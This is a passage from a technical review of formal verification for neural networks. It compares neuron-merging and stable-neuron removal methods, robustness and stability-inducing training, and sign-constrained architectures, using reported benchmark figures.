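They also reduced ReLU networks with six layers of 100, 200 and 500 neurons, at a radius of 0.001. They describe the reductions as very similar to those Ashok and colleagues achieved without formal guarantees. This doesn't show that the new method finds the same redundancy, because each of its reduced networks has to cover only a tiny region around one image, while Ashok and colleagues needed one reduced network to work on a whole data set.

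The table gives the share of neurons left in a more detailed experiment on two 6×200 networks, one with ReLU and one with sigmoid neurons. If some images verified on the original network could not be verified on the reduced one, the share that could is in brackets.

| Tolerance | ReLU, radius 0.005 | ReLU, radius 0.002 | ReLU, radius 0.001 | Sigmoid, radius 0.005 | Sigmoid, radius 0.002 | Sigmoid, radius 0.001 |
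|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% (76%) | 36% (95%) | 31% (92%) | 24% (69%) | 16% (94%) | 13% (98%) |
| 0.01 | 55% | 36% | 28% | 37% (99%) | 30% (99%) | 28% |
| 0.005 | 56% | 35% | 29% | 42% | 35% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 56% | 35% | 29% | 51% | 47% | 45% |
| 0.0001 | 56% | 35% | 29% | 64% | 60% | 59% |

In the ReLU network, making the tolerance a thousand times larger changes the share of neurons removed by at most three percentage points, while changing the radius has a much larger effect. This suggests that most of the removed neurons are off throughout the region, and Ladner and Althoff give the same explanation. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the method collects only neurons whose output never exceeds 0.0001 in the region. About 71% of the neurons meet this condition at the smallest radius, and fewer do at larger radii.

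The experiment allowed ReLU neurons to merge only around a common value of zero, so two active neurons with nearly identical outputs could not merge unless those outputs were close to zero. The high reduction rates therefore show that many neurons are inactive for any one image, but they do not show that the active neurons duplicate each other.

A larger tolerance can even leave more neurons. At a radius of 0.001, 31% of neurons remain with a tolerance of 0.1, compared with 28% with a tolerance of 0.01. Coarse merging in early layers widens the ranges in later ones, so fewer neurons there qualify for merging.

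Sigmoid neurons behave differently because they approach 0 and 1 without reaching them. A sigmoid's output falls below 0.1 once its input is below about −2.2, but falls below 0.0001 only once its input is below about −9.2. A smaller tolerance therefore requires neurons to be closer to their limits, and the share of the network left at a radius of 0.001 ranges from 13% to 59% depending on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the sigmoid network shrank at least as much as the ReLU network at every radius, and at least 99% of the images remained verifiable.

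Removing a sigmoid neuron probably also saves more work than removing an always-off ReLU. Verifiers already treat such a ReLU as linear, but they have to approximate a sigmoid even when its output hardly changes.

Ladner and Althoff found that verification time fell roughly in proportion to the share of neurons left. This saved little time in absolute terms, because verifying the original sigmoid network took only 0.97 seconds per image. On one difficult image, with a radius of 0.01, the proof needed at least 30% of the neurons.

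On the ACAS Xu query, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. The verifier had to split the input region into smaller pieces, and it used the same reduced network, built for the whole region, on every piece. A separate network for each piece could have been smaller, since more neurons are stable in a smaller region. The weak reduction may therefore be partly due to the size of the region, so it is not clear evidence that the network is compact.

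### Removing stable neurons exactly

If most of the removable ReLU neurons are stable, a method can remove them without approximation error. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) presents REDNet, a tool that does this. It deletes neurons that are always off and replaces a layer's always-on neurons, which pass on their weighted sums unchanged, with a smaller set.

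In the REDNet example, five ReLU neurons feed two outputs. One neuron is always off, three are always on and one is unstable. The three always-on neurons contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to the first output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the second, so two neurons can compute these sums instead. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the first sum can fall to −1, and a ReLU would set negative values to zero. REDNet therefore adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. The layer shrinks from five neurons to three and computes exactly the same outputs.

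The number of replacement neurons equals the size of the next layer, so REDNet works backwards from the output. For example, in a network with ten outputs and six hidden layers, each with ten unstable neurons and many always-on ones, the last hidden layer shrinks to 20 neurons, the one before it to 30, and the first to 70. The reduced size depends mostly on the number of unstable neurons and on depth. Making layers wider does not increase the reduced size if the extra neurons are stable.

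The original networks had 10.6 times as many ReLU neurons as the reduced ones on average, and 95 times as many in the best case. On the reduced networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran 1.5 times as fast on average and proved more properties within the same time limit. PRIMA, another verifier, ran about twice as fast and verified 60.6% more images. These results are better evidence than the Marabou experiments that network size affects the performance of strong verifiers. α,β-CROWN already avoids splitting stable neurons, so it probably runs faster because the bounds take less computation.

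This requires a small input region. Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) note in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction* that exact compression can remove only a minority of neurons if the result must hold for every input.

Researchers still use stable neurons in this way. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) removes them before running a computationally demanding optimization, and cites earlier work in which more than half of the neurons in common vision networks can be inactive. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* also shifts the constants of neurons that are almost always off, so that they are always off and can be deleted. This changes the network's function, so a proof about the changed network does not automatically hold for the original.

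### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, merging can use redundancy in the image. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so neighbouring neurons, which share weights, often have similar values too. These values are usually not at the limits of the activation function. In a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid neurons, Ladner and Althoff could merge almost no neurons around the values 0 and 1, but many around the midpoints of the neurons' ranges.

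One example is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, which has 3,072 pixel values. Just 21 groups are enough to cover them all with a radius of 0.01, and the number of distinct colours falls from 983 to 178. A picture with more texture would presumably need more groups, so the reduction depends on the image as well as the network.

Merging pixels before they enter the network also saves time. On the convolutional MNIST network, merging left an average of 28 of the 784 inputs and cut the total time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. Much of this saving probably comes from the uniform black background of MNIST images.

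On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, about 10% of the neurons remained on average at a radius of 0.01. The networks differ in size, but roughly the same number of neurons remained in the fourth layer of each, whereas wider networks always kept more neurons in the accuracy-based experiments. This similarity would be expected if the image determined how many different values the layer needs, but one layer in three networks is too little evidence to establish a rule.

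The reduction of the largest network, which had up to 32,768 neurons in a layer, also depended on the radius, although less so in the later layers. In the convolutional MNIST networks with a fixed tolerance, the number of remaining neurons stayed low in the later layers with ReLU but rose again with sigmoid and tanh.

### Abstractions that are exact at one input

Manino and colleagues look for a compromise between the two approaches. Their method, GINNACER, gives upper and lower bounds that hold for every input and coincide at one chosen input, called the centre. It removes ReLU operations and keeps the linear part of each neuron.

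The method first uses the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) to rewrite every neuron that is on at the centre of the input region, so that all the ReLUs are off there. It then lets a group of neurons share one ReLU, whose weights are the largest in the group, as in sign-based merging. It accepts a group only if the shared ReLU is also off at the centre, so that the merge causes no error there.

The two pairs of neurons from the earlier merging example illustrate this. Let both inputs be 1 at the centre. The similar pair has weights (2, −1) and (2.1, −0.9), which the rewriting turns into (−2, 1) and (−2.1, 0.9). Taking the larger weight for each input gives (−2, 1), which sums to −1 at the centre, so the merge is allowed. The dissimilar pair, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), becomes (−2, 1) and (1, −2). The larger weights are then (1, 1), which sum to 2, so GINNACER does not merge these neurons. Because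 of this condition, GINNACER's results are more closely related to neuron similarity than the results of a method that only needs narrow ranges.

In a small test, Manino and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 64 neurons to compute a function of one number. GINNACER kept 9 of the 64 ReLUs in the first layer and 55 in the second. This agrees with the theoretical argument that neurons are easy to merge when the layer before them is narrow. Merging first-layer neurons involves comparing only one input weight and a constant for each, while second-layer neurons have 64 input weights each.

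They then applied the method to the ACAS Xu networks, a 6×256 MNIST network, a network that detects unusual machine sounds, and a convolutional network that recognizes whether a photograph contains a person. They used 1,000 centres for each of the last three. The share of ReLUs remaining varied greatly between networks, between layers of the same network, and between centres, so a single reduction rate for a network can be misleading even when the method stays the same.

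GINNACER removed a larger share of ReLUs from the large layers of the convolutional network. Manino and colleagues suggest this is because each neuron there has only a few inputs. That is plausible, since the max rule adds error for every input weight that differs. They also speculate that bottleneck layers, which take in many values and pass on few, affect the result. They leave open whether the "compressibility limit" they observe is a basic property of the network or a result of how their algorithm forms groups. Testing another grouping algorithm on the same networks could help answer this, because a basic limit should not depend on the algorithm.

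With about the same number of ReLUs, GINNACER's bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than those of Elboher and colleagues' method. However, Manino and colleagues measured the width of the bounds at sampled inputs and did not run any verification queries. The abstract networks also took about eight times as long to evaluate as the originals for ACAS Xu and about four times as long for MNIST, although Manino and colleagues had not optimized their code for speed.

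### Provable explanations

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) used Ladner and Althoff's merging to search for a small set of pixels that guarantees a network's label. If these pixels keep their values, no change to the others within the perturbation radius can alter the label. The safety margins shrink as the search proceeds.

The search starts with all pixels fixed and frees them one at a time, each only if a proof shows that the label still cannot change. The method first uses a merged network with 10% of the original neurons and adds ten percentage points whenever the proof fails because of the merging. The final set of pixels is the same as with the original network.

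The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds on photographs of traffic signs. These savings of 36 to 56% are much smaller than the 85 to 95% reduction in neurons on simple MNIST queries.

The smallest networks could not finish the task. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, a search using 10% of the neurons left an average of 507 of the 784 pixels fixed. With 50% of the neurons, the number fell to 286, and when the search increased the share of neurons gradually, it fell to 204. As the search frees more pixels, each proof has to cover more possible changes, and the network has to keep more of its neurons.

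Bassan and colleagues also compared activation functions. The table gives the average number of pixels still fixed when time ran out, so lower numbers are better.

| Images | Activation | Time limit | Original network | With merging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 20 s | 440 | 380 | −14% |
| MNIST | Sigmoid | 100 s | 409 | 204 | −50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 | −31% |
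| CIFAR-10 | Sigmoid | 1,000 s | 577 | 309 | −46% |
| Traffic signs | ReLU | 2,000 s | 849 | 701 | −17% |
| Traffic signs | Sigmoid | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 | −54% |

(The last figure with merging comes from the paper's main results. The comparison of activation functions prints 101.7 instead, which is the standard deviation of another result and probably a copying error.)

Merging helped more with sigmoid neurons than with ReLUs on all three datasets, but only the CIFAR-10 results are directly comparable because the time limits differ for MNIST and traffic signs. This supports the idea that removing a sigmoid neuron saves more work than removing a ReLU that is always off.

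The time per query also suggests that many ReLU neurons in the CIFAR-10 network are off. Queries took 0.35 seconds when the method aimed to keep 10% of the neurons and 0.90 seconds at 50%, but only 0.93 seconds at 90%. Even the smallest tolerance removes every neuron that is always off, so if about half the neurons are off, aiming to keep 60% or 90% produces almost the same network. For the two sigmoid networks, the time kept rising up to 90%.

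Bassan and colleagues write that the benefit becomes much larger in bigger models with more nonlinear neurons. On a language benchmark with few such neurons, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds. But in their test of three CIFAR-10 networks, the percentage saved did not rise with network size. Merging saved 29% of the time on the small network, 25% on the medium one and 29% on the large one. The absolute saving grew from 136 to 570 seconds only because the large network took longer to begin with.

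### Checkable proofs and transformers

Verifiers can contain bugs, so some also output a proof, which an independent program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* combines such a proof about the reduced network with a proof that the reduction is sound. It replaces each interval constant with either two inequalities or an extra input with a limited range, so that Marabou can read the reduced network.

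The paper contains no experiments, so the size of these proofs and the time they take are still unknown. According to the paper, they should be shorter because the networks are smaller. For ReLU networks, the saving may be modest. The length of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on how often it splits a neuron into its two states, and it does not need to split the always-off neurons that account for most of the reduction.

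Residual networks have connections that skip layers, so the layer-by-layer scheme does not apply to them directly. Zhong and colleagues first rewrite these networks as ordinary sequences of layers, then remove the stable neurons.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to analyze because their attention layers multiply activations by each other. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage. Its method computes tighter bounds on these products without removing any neurons. The transformers it studies also contain ordinary ReLU layers, where region-specific merging should be possible in principle. But the ranges of these neurons depend on the bounds from earlier attention layers, and if those bounds are loose, few neurons will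 have ranges narrow enough to merge.

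## Training experiments with robustness and stable neurons

REDNet removes stable neurons exactly, so the size of the reduced network depends mostly on the number of unstable neurons. Training can change that number considerably. Several research groups have trained networks to be more robust or easier to verify and counted their stable neurons, but few have measured how much those networks can then shrink.

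### Three kinds of training and their effect on neuron bounds

Ordinary training minimizes a network's average loss on the training inputs, while robust training aims to minimize the worst loss within some perturbation radius of each input. Finding the exact worst case is too slow during training, so the methods below approximate it or use a substitute.

Adversarial training searches for a high-loss input near each training input. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within a set radius of the training input, takes several steps that raise the loss, and clips the result to stay within that radius. The Madry method trains on the inputs this attack finds. TRADES trains on the original inputs and adds a penalty if the attack changes the network's output. Both methods use only the network's output at individual points, so neither directly limits the range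 of values a hidden neuron can take.

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The standard way to get the bound is interval propagation, which calculates each neuron's range from the ranges in the previous layer. For example, in the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output and y both lie between 0 and 2. Since the loss depends on the final ranges, training narrows the ranges in all earlier layers. Two newer variants lose less accuracy. SABR propagates only a small box around an attacked input, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss from an attack.

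The third kind of training penalizes unstable neurons. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, introduced a penalty known as ReLU Stable. For a neuron whose weighted sum has the lower bound l and the upper bound u, it is

−tanh(1 + u × l).

If both bounds have the same sign, the neuron is stable, u × l is positive, and the penalty is close to −1. A neuron with bounds of −1 and 2 gets a penalty of 0.76, and training can lower it by moving both bounds to the same side of zero. However, when the bounds are loose, such as −10 and 10, u × l is −100 and a small change in either bound barely changes the penalty.

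Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training alone leaves verification very slow. With an hour per image, their verifier could prove robustness for only 19% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.1. They then penalized the absolute size of the weights, deleted very small weights, and removed ReLUs that rarely changed state. This raised the share to 91.6%, with a limit of two minutes per image. ReLU Stable raised it further to 94.3% and cut the average solving time from 6.4 to 0.5 seconds, but lowered accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, it raised the share proved from 7.1% to 20.3%, but accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%.

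### The consistency loss

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, penalize neurons that change state between an input and a nearby one. Unlike ReLU Stable, their method needs no bounds during training. In its ideal form, the loss for an input x with label y is

CE(f(x), y) − β × min C(x, x′),

where CE is the usual classification loss, C(x, x′) is the number of neurons in the same state at x and x′, and the minimum covers every x′ in the region around x. The constant β sets the weight of consistency relative to accuracy.

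C changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. The method replaces it with a smooth score, which it computes as follows:

1. Pick a random x′ in the region.
2. For each hidden layer, list the neurons' weighted sums at x and at x′, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 if they are proportional.
3. Divide the similarity by 2 for the smallest layer, by 4 for the next smallest, and so on, then add up the results.
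4. Subtract a measure of the difference between the two outputs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
5. Move x′ a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and keep it within the region. Repeat this ten times.
6. Use the final x′ to update the network's weights.

The smooth score is a rough substitute for counting states. If two neurons have weighted sums of 10 and 0.1 at x, and 10 and −0.1 at x′, the second neuron has changed state, but the cosine similarity is still 0.9998. A high score also doesn't guarantee that neurons keep the same state across the rest of the region, so a verifier still has to compute bounds to establish which ones are stable.

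### Comparing the methods on the same networks

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared their method with TRADES, Madry and ReLU Stable, using three architectures for each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network for 400 epochs and then ran α,β-CROWN on test images. For MNIST, they trained at a radius of 0.3 and ran verification on 1,000 images at three radii, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table gives the results for the largest MNIST network, which has 1.9 million parameters.

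| | TRADES | Madry | ReLU Stable | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Stable neurons, radius 0.1 | 78.4% | 69.3% | 48.4% | 92.1% |
| Images verified, radius 0.1 | 94.5% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 96.6% |
| Stable neurons, radius 0.2 | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 68.7% |
| Images verified, radius 0.2 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 46.3% |
| Stable neurons, radius 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% |
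| Images verified, radius 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.1, the verifier still worked on the ReLU Stable network, even though over half the neurons were unstable. At 0.2, it could verify a substantial share of images only after consistency training. At 0.3, it verified none, although all four networks still classified 91 to 92% of images correctly under a 100-step attack. Many of these images may therefore be robust even though the verifier can't prove it. The layer sizes imply 48,064 ReLUs, so even with 52.5% of them stable, about 22,800 are unstable.

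ReLU Stable produced the fewest stable neurons, which is surprising because it is designed to increase their number. This may be because its penalty flattens out when a neuron's bounds are wide. Interval bounds get looser with each layer, and this network has six ReLU layers, so many neurons may have had bounds too wide for the penalty to affect. The settings may also have been unsuitable, because Liu, Zhao and colleagues reused those from the original paper, whereas Xiao and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight for each dataset and radius. ReLU Stable did better on smaller networks. On the mid-sized Fashion-MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, 30.0% of images were verified with ReLU Stable, compared with 17.4% with consistency training.

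Consistency training lowered accuracy slightly on MNIST but more on harder datasets. It reached 81.6% on the largest Fashion-MNIST network, compared with 86.2 to 89.3% for the other methods, and 64.9% on the largest CIFAR-10 network, compared with 69.5 to 75.5%.

A method that gives up accuracy can gain stability by producing a simpler network, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues also compared networks of similar accuracy. They fine-tuned the largest CIFAR-10 network with each method at a radius of 2/255, aiming for about 77 to 78% accuracy. With consistency training, 80.1% of neurons were stable and 25.6% of images were verified, compared with 17 to 28% of neurons and at most 5.5% of images for the other methods. Much of this advantage disappeared at higher accuracy. When consistency training kept accuracy at 83.3%, close to the 84.2% of ordinary training, only 5.6% of neurons were stable and 1%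 of images were verified.

They also varied β on the smallest CIFAR-10 network, using 50 queries.

| β | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 76.0% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| Stable neurons | 4.8% | 42.1% | 60.9% | 71.8% | 74.3% |
| Queries verified | 0% | 22% | 34% | 32% | 32% |

Above β = 3, more neurons became stable but the share of queries verified stopped rising. Average verification time still fell, from 40 seconds at β = 3 to 19 seconds at β = 9.

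Combining methods brought the largest gains. Adding the consistency loss to ReLU Stable on the largest MNIST network raised the share verified from 1.5% to 88.5% at a radius of 0.2, and from zero to 38.9% at 0.3, while accuracy fell by only half a point. Consistency training may narrow the bounds enough for the ReLU Stable penalty to take effect, but no experiment has tested this explanation. Other combinations reduced accuracy more. Adding consistency to Madry training lowered it by 5.7 points on the mid-sized MNIST network, 13.0 points on the largest Fashion-MNIST network and 14.2 points on the smallest CIFAR-10 network.

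### How certified training compares

The main comparison leaves out certified training. In a separate test of SABR, a certified training method, on the smallest MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, accuracy was 89% and 22% of queries were verified, compared with 98% and 100% for consistency training. This SABR network was probably poorly tuned. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports 99.1% accuracy and 98.4% of images verified with SABR at the same radius, although on a larger network.

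Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained one seven-layer convolutional architecture with six certified methods and two adversarial ones. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, they verified 93.6 to 94.0% of images for every certified method. They could not verify any of the first ten images for the adversarially trained networks, even with 1,000 seconds per image. Certified training therefore looks stronger than consistency training at large radii, but the two papers used different architectures, verifiers and time limits.

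Certified training also made nearly all the neurons stable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds left only 1.3 to 3.4% of neurons possibly unstable. But accuracy was much lower, at 67.5% for interval training and 78.8% for MTL-IBP, compared with 91.3% for ordinary training and 88.7% for adversarial training.

### From stable neurons to smaller networks

REDNet deletes always-off neurons and replaces always-on ones with a smaller set. Zhong and colleagues proved that both steps leave the network's output unchanged on the input region, so a network with fewer unstable neurons can shrink further without error.

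In the largest MNIST network, about 14,800 neurons are unstable at a radius of 0.1 after Madry training and 3,800 after consistency training. These counts give a rough idea of the size of a reduced network, which would need somewhat more neurons because the always-on ones need replacements. Nobody has run REDNet on these networks, but Zhong and colleagues reduced an MNIST network with the same number of layers and ReLUs, trained with DiffAI, an early form of interval training. On average, 3,251 of its 48,064 neurons remained.

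Their other results also suggest that certified training helps. Networks trained with certified methods, alone or mixed with adversarial training, kept 2.5% to 9.8% of their neurons, and one adversarially trained network kept 10.4%. Networks listed as having no special training kept 9.1% to 64.6%. But the networks also differ in architecture and size, and the queries used different radii, so training may not explain the gap.

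Two of the supposedly untrained networks appear to be the "A" and "B" networks from the 2022 verification competition. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), both had the same architecture and adversarial training, but B was trained against a stronger attack. They are therefore a rare pair that differs only in training. REDNet removed 59% of the neurons from A and 61% from B. However, the benchmark sets the radius for each image at 0.7 times the smallest perturbation that made the network misclassify it, up to a limit. The more robust network therefore tends to be tested at larger radii, which make more neurons unstable, so the small difference in neurons removed doesn't show that the training had little effect.

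The clearest evidence that training affects reduction comes from Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*. They trained the same fully connected architectures with different penalties on the absolute size of the weights, using five random starts for each setting. They then removed stable neurons in a way that kept the network's output the same on every valid input.

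Networks trained without the penalty could lose almost no neurons. With a large enough penalty, the larger MNIST networks could lose about 20% of their neurons and remain as accurate as those trained without it. Moderate penalties improved accuracy in 17 of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset, and in 14 of those the more accurate networks could also shrink. Training can therefore make a network more reducible without making it less accurate, although the gain was modest.

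Over-approximate merging could benefit in another way, because narrower ranges make it more precise. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured a related quantity called tightness, which is the width of the exact output range divided by the width that interval propagation gives, for a very small region around an input. On a CIFAR-10 network trained at a radius of 8/255, tightness was 0.007 after adversarial training and 0.977 after interval training.

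Interval propagation gives the same result as replacing every neuron in every layer with its range, which is the extreme case of merging. Merging this way would make the output range about 140 times too wide on the adversarially trained network but only about 2% too wide on the interval-trained one. Real abstractions merge fewer neurons and lose less precision.

A stable neuron can still have a wide range. For example, a neuron whose value varies from 5 to 50 is always on, but replacing it with that range would add a large error. The ReLU Stable penalty rewards bounds on the same side of zero, even if they are far apart. Liu, Zhao and colleagues expect consistency training to tighten bounds, but they report only the share of stable neurons, without separating those always on from those always off.

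That distinction matters because most of the ReLU neurons that Ladner and Althoff's method removes seem to be always off. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that certified training leaves fewer neurons active than ordinary training, so it may suit this method. But no study discussed here trains one architecture in several ways and measures how far over-approximate merging can shrink each version. It is therefore still a conjecture that such training improves merging, and none of these losses directly pushes active neurons to become copies of one another.

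### How width affects certified training

Wide networks start certified training with looser interval bounds. Mao, Müller and colleagues proved that in a two-layer linear network with random weights, tightness (the size of the exact output range divided by that of the interval range) falls in proportion to 1/√width. With 500 hidden neurons, the exact range is only about 5.6% as wide as the interval range. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth. Training then has to adjust the weights to tighten the bounds.

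Width still helped after training. In seven-layer networks with 0.5 to 16 times the standard width, interval bounds could certify a larger share of the training images as width increased, but the gains shrank and tightness slowly fell. Adding layers helped only up to a depth of seven.

The gains on test images were small. Making the standard network two or four times wider changed the share of certified images by −0.2 to +1.2 percentage points. The paper reports an improvement in every setting, but its figures include one decrease, from 34.17% to 33.98% for interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

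Width does not make up for a radius that is too large. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) describes two-layer networks trained to distinguish the digits 2 and 5. At a radius of 0.04, networks with 80,000 hidden neurons still had a large error after interval training, and at larger radii the networks did no better than guessing. These experiments kept the radius fixed, whereas certified training usually increases it gradually to make training more stable.

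Neither paper reports how the number of unstable neurons changes with width. If every extra neuron were always off, removing them exactly would leave a network of about the same size at any width. But the fall in tightness suggests that merging active neurons could become less precise in wider networks, even after certified training.

### Does abstraction still help after such training?

Training can speed up verification so much that abstraction might add little. When Xiao and colleagues used a strong ReLU Stable penalty, the network had 16% as many unstable neurons as without it, verification was 65 times faster, and accuracy fell by one point. By comparison, exact removal made α,β-CROWN only 1.12 to 2.52 times as fast on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues highlight.

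Removing stable neurons adds less because modern verifiers already avoid splitting them. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents a verifier that also detects neurons that become stable during the search, once it has fixed the states of others. The verifier does not retrain or change the network.

Even so, the 2.52-fold speed-up came from a network with mixed adversarial and certified training, which shrank to a fortieth of its size. The 1.12-fold speed-up came from an undefended network that lost only about a third of its neurons. This kind of training and neuron removal can therefore work together, although the first network was also far larger, which may explain part of the difference.

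The type of certified training also affects how much abstraction could add. Mao, Balauca and Vechev checked their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with interval bounds, with tighter linear bounds, and with MN-BaB, a verifier that splits neurons into cases. The last three columns give the share of test images certified.

| Training | Accuracy | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
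| Interval | 67.5% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

After interval training, plain interval bounds certify nearly every image that MN-BaB can. Merging neurons would probably preserve most of these proofs but save little time. MTL-IBP gives a more accurate network, but most of its proofs need MN-BaB, which is slower. Shrinking this network could save time, but merging too many neurons would bring the bounds close to plain intervals, which prove almost nothing for this network.

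Exact removal avoids this problem because it loses no precision. At most 3.4% of this network's neurons are unstable. Certifying the 10,000 test images took about 75 hours. If removal made this 1.5 to 2.5 times faster, as it did for α,β-CROWN on other networks, it would save roughly 25 to 45 hours.

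## Building networks whose neurons can be merged

Training for robustness or stable neurons makes some networks easier to shrink, but only as a side effect. A designer could instead aim for mergeable neurons from the start. One option is to restrict the signs of the weights, because the method of Elboher and colleagues has to copy neurons before merging them when the signs are mixed.

### Non-negative weights and convexity

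A ReLU network with one output and no negative weights after the first hidden layer needs no copies. However, it can compute only convex functions of its input, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. The reason is as follows:

1. The sum entering each first-layer neuron is linear in the input, and linear functions are convex.
2. ReLU is convex and never decreases, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function.
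3. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights also gives a convex function. The sums entering the next layer are therefore convex, and step 2 applies again.

For example, no such network can output 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. A convex function's value at 0 is at most the average of its values at −1 and 1, which here is 0.

*Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this design and also connected the input directly to every later layer, through weights that can have either sign. An ordinary network can carry a value x through a hidden layer as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but this requires a negative weight. The direct connections make merging harder, because the merge rule adds error wherever two neurons' incoming weights differ. On MNIST, these connections would give every neuron in the later layers another 784 weights to match.

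For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, the sign constraint excludes only non-convex functions. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that input-convex networks can compute every convex function that these networks can. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) notes that a ReLU network with non-negative weights may approximate a non-convex function arbitrarily badly, even if that function always increases.

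Training must also keep the weights non-negative, usually by setting negative weights to zero after every update, as *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) describes. Standard starting weights work poorly under this constraint because they rely on positive and negative terms cancelling. If a neuron has 100 inputs of about 1 and weights of about 0.1 in size, their weighted sum is about 1 when the signs are random but about 10 when all the weights are positive. This growth repeats in every layer.

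Convex networks can still be useful classifiers. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, studied two-class problems that need a guarantee against only one kind of error, such as malware passing as harmless software. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so a positive score stays positive until the input has moved by at least the score divided by the slope. If the score is 3 and the absolute slopes for all pixels add up to 60, no change of less than 0.05 per pixel can alter the label. Computing this guarantee takes one evaluation of the network and one gradient.

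Pfrommer and colleagues also gave the network each pixel's absolute distance from its average value, which lets the classifier as a whole be non-convex. They showed that even without this addition, a convex classifier can separate every cat from every dog in CIFAR-10's training images. Separating the training images doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones, but the robustness radii they certified on several two-class tasks were competitive with those of leading methods.

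Convexity also removes much of the need for merging. A convex function on a box-shaped region reaches its maximum at a corner, so 32 evaluations would be enough to prove that the output of a convex network with five inputs, the same number as in ACAS Xu, stays below a threshold. Proving that the output stays above a threshold is easy with any number of inputs, because finding the minimum of such a network is a linear program. Merging could therefore help mainly in proving upper limits on the outputs of networks with many inputs. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) uses the architecture for a related reason, as a stand-in for more complicated functions inside optimisation problems.

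### Avoiding copies without convexity

Requiring weights to be non-positive instead of non-negative removes the convexity limit. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) proved that ReLU networks with three hidden layers and only non-positive weights can approximate any function whose output never falls when an input rises, including non-convex ones.

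This design also suits merging. Raising a neuron lowers every neuron it feeds, so the labels "increasing" and "decreasing" alternate from layer to layer. All neurons in a layer have the same label, and none needs a copy. A small network shows that the function need not be convex:

- The first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which add up to |x|.
- The second layer computes h = ReLU(1 − |x|).
- The third layer computes ReLU(1 − h), and the output is 1 minus this value.

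Every weight after the first layer is −1. The network outputs 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, which no convex network can do.

If the first layer's weights can have either sign, the output no longer has to rise with the inputs. This has the same effect as giving the network both x and −x. An input that is higher than another in x is lower in −x, so the requirement that the output never falls as the inputs rise doesn't constrain any pair of different inputs. By Sartor and colleagues' theorem, such a network can fit any finite set of training points as closely as desired. Sign splitting adds no neurons for a query about a single output, but a query that compares two outputs of the same network still needs two copies of each neuron.

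Networks built this way probably need more neurons. One construction in the same paper uses a first-layer neuron for each pair of data points, which would be about 1.8 billion for the 60,000 MNIST training images. Trained networks might need far fewer, but *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) found that networks with non-negative weights can need many more neurons than unrestricted ones to approximate the same increasing function. Sartor and colleagues also say that sign constraints make training hard, and propose a version that instead adapts the activation function to each weight's sign. They report that it compares well with earlier networks of this kind, but did not try merging its neurons.

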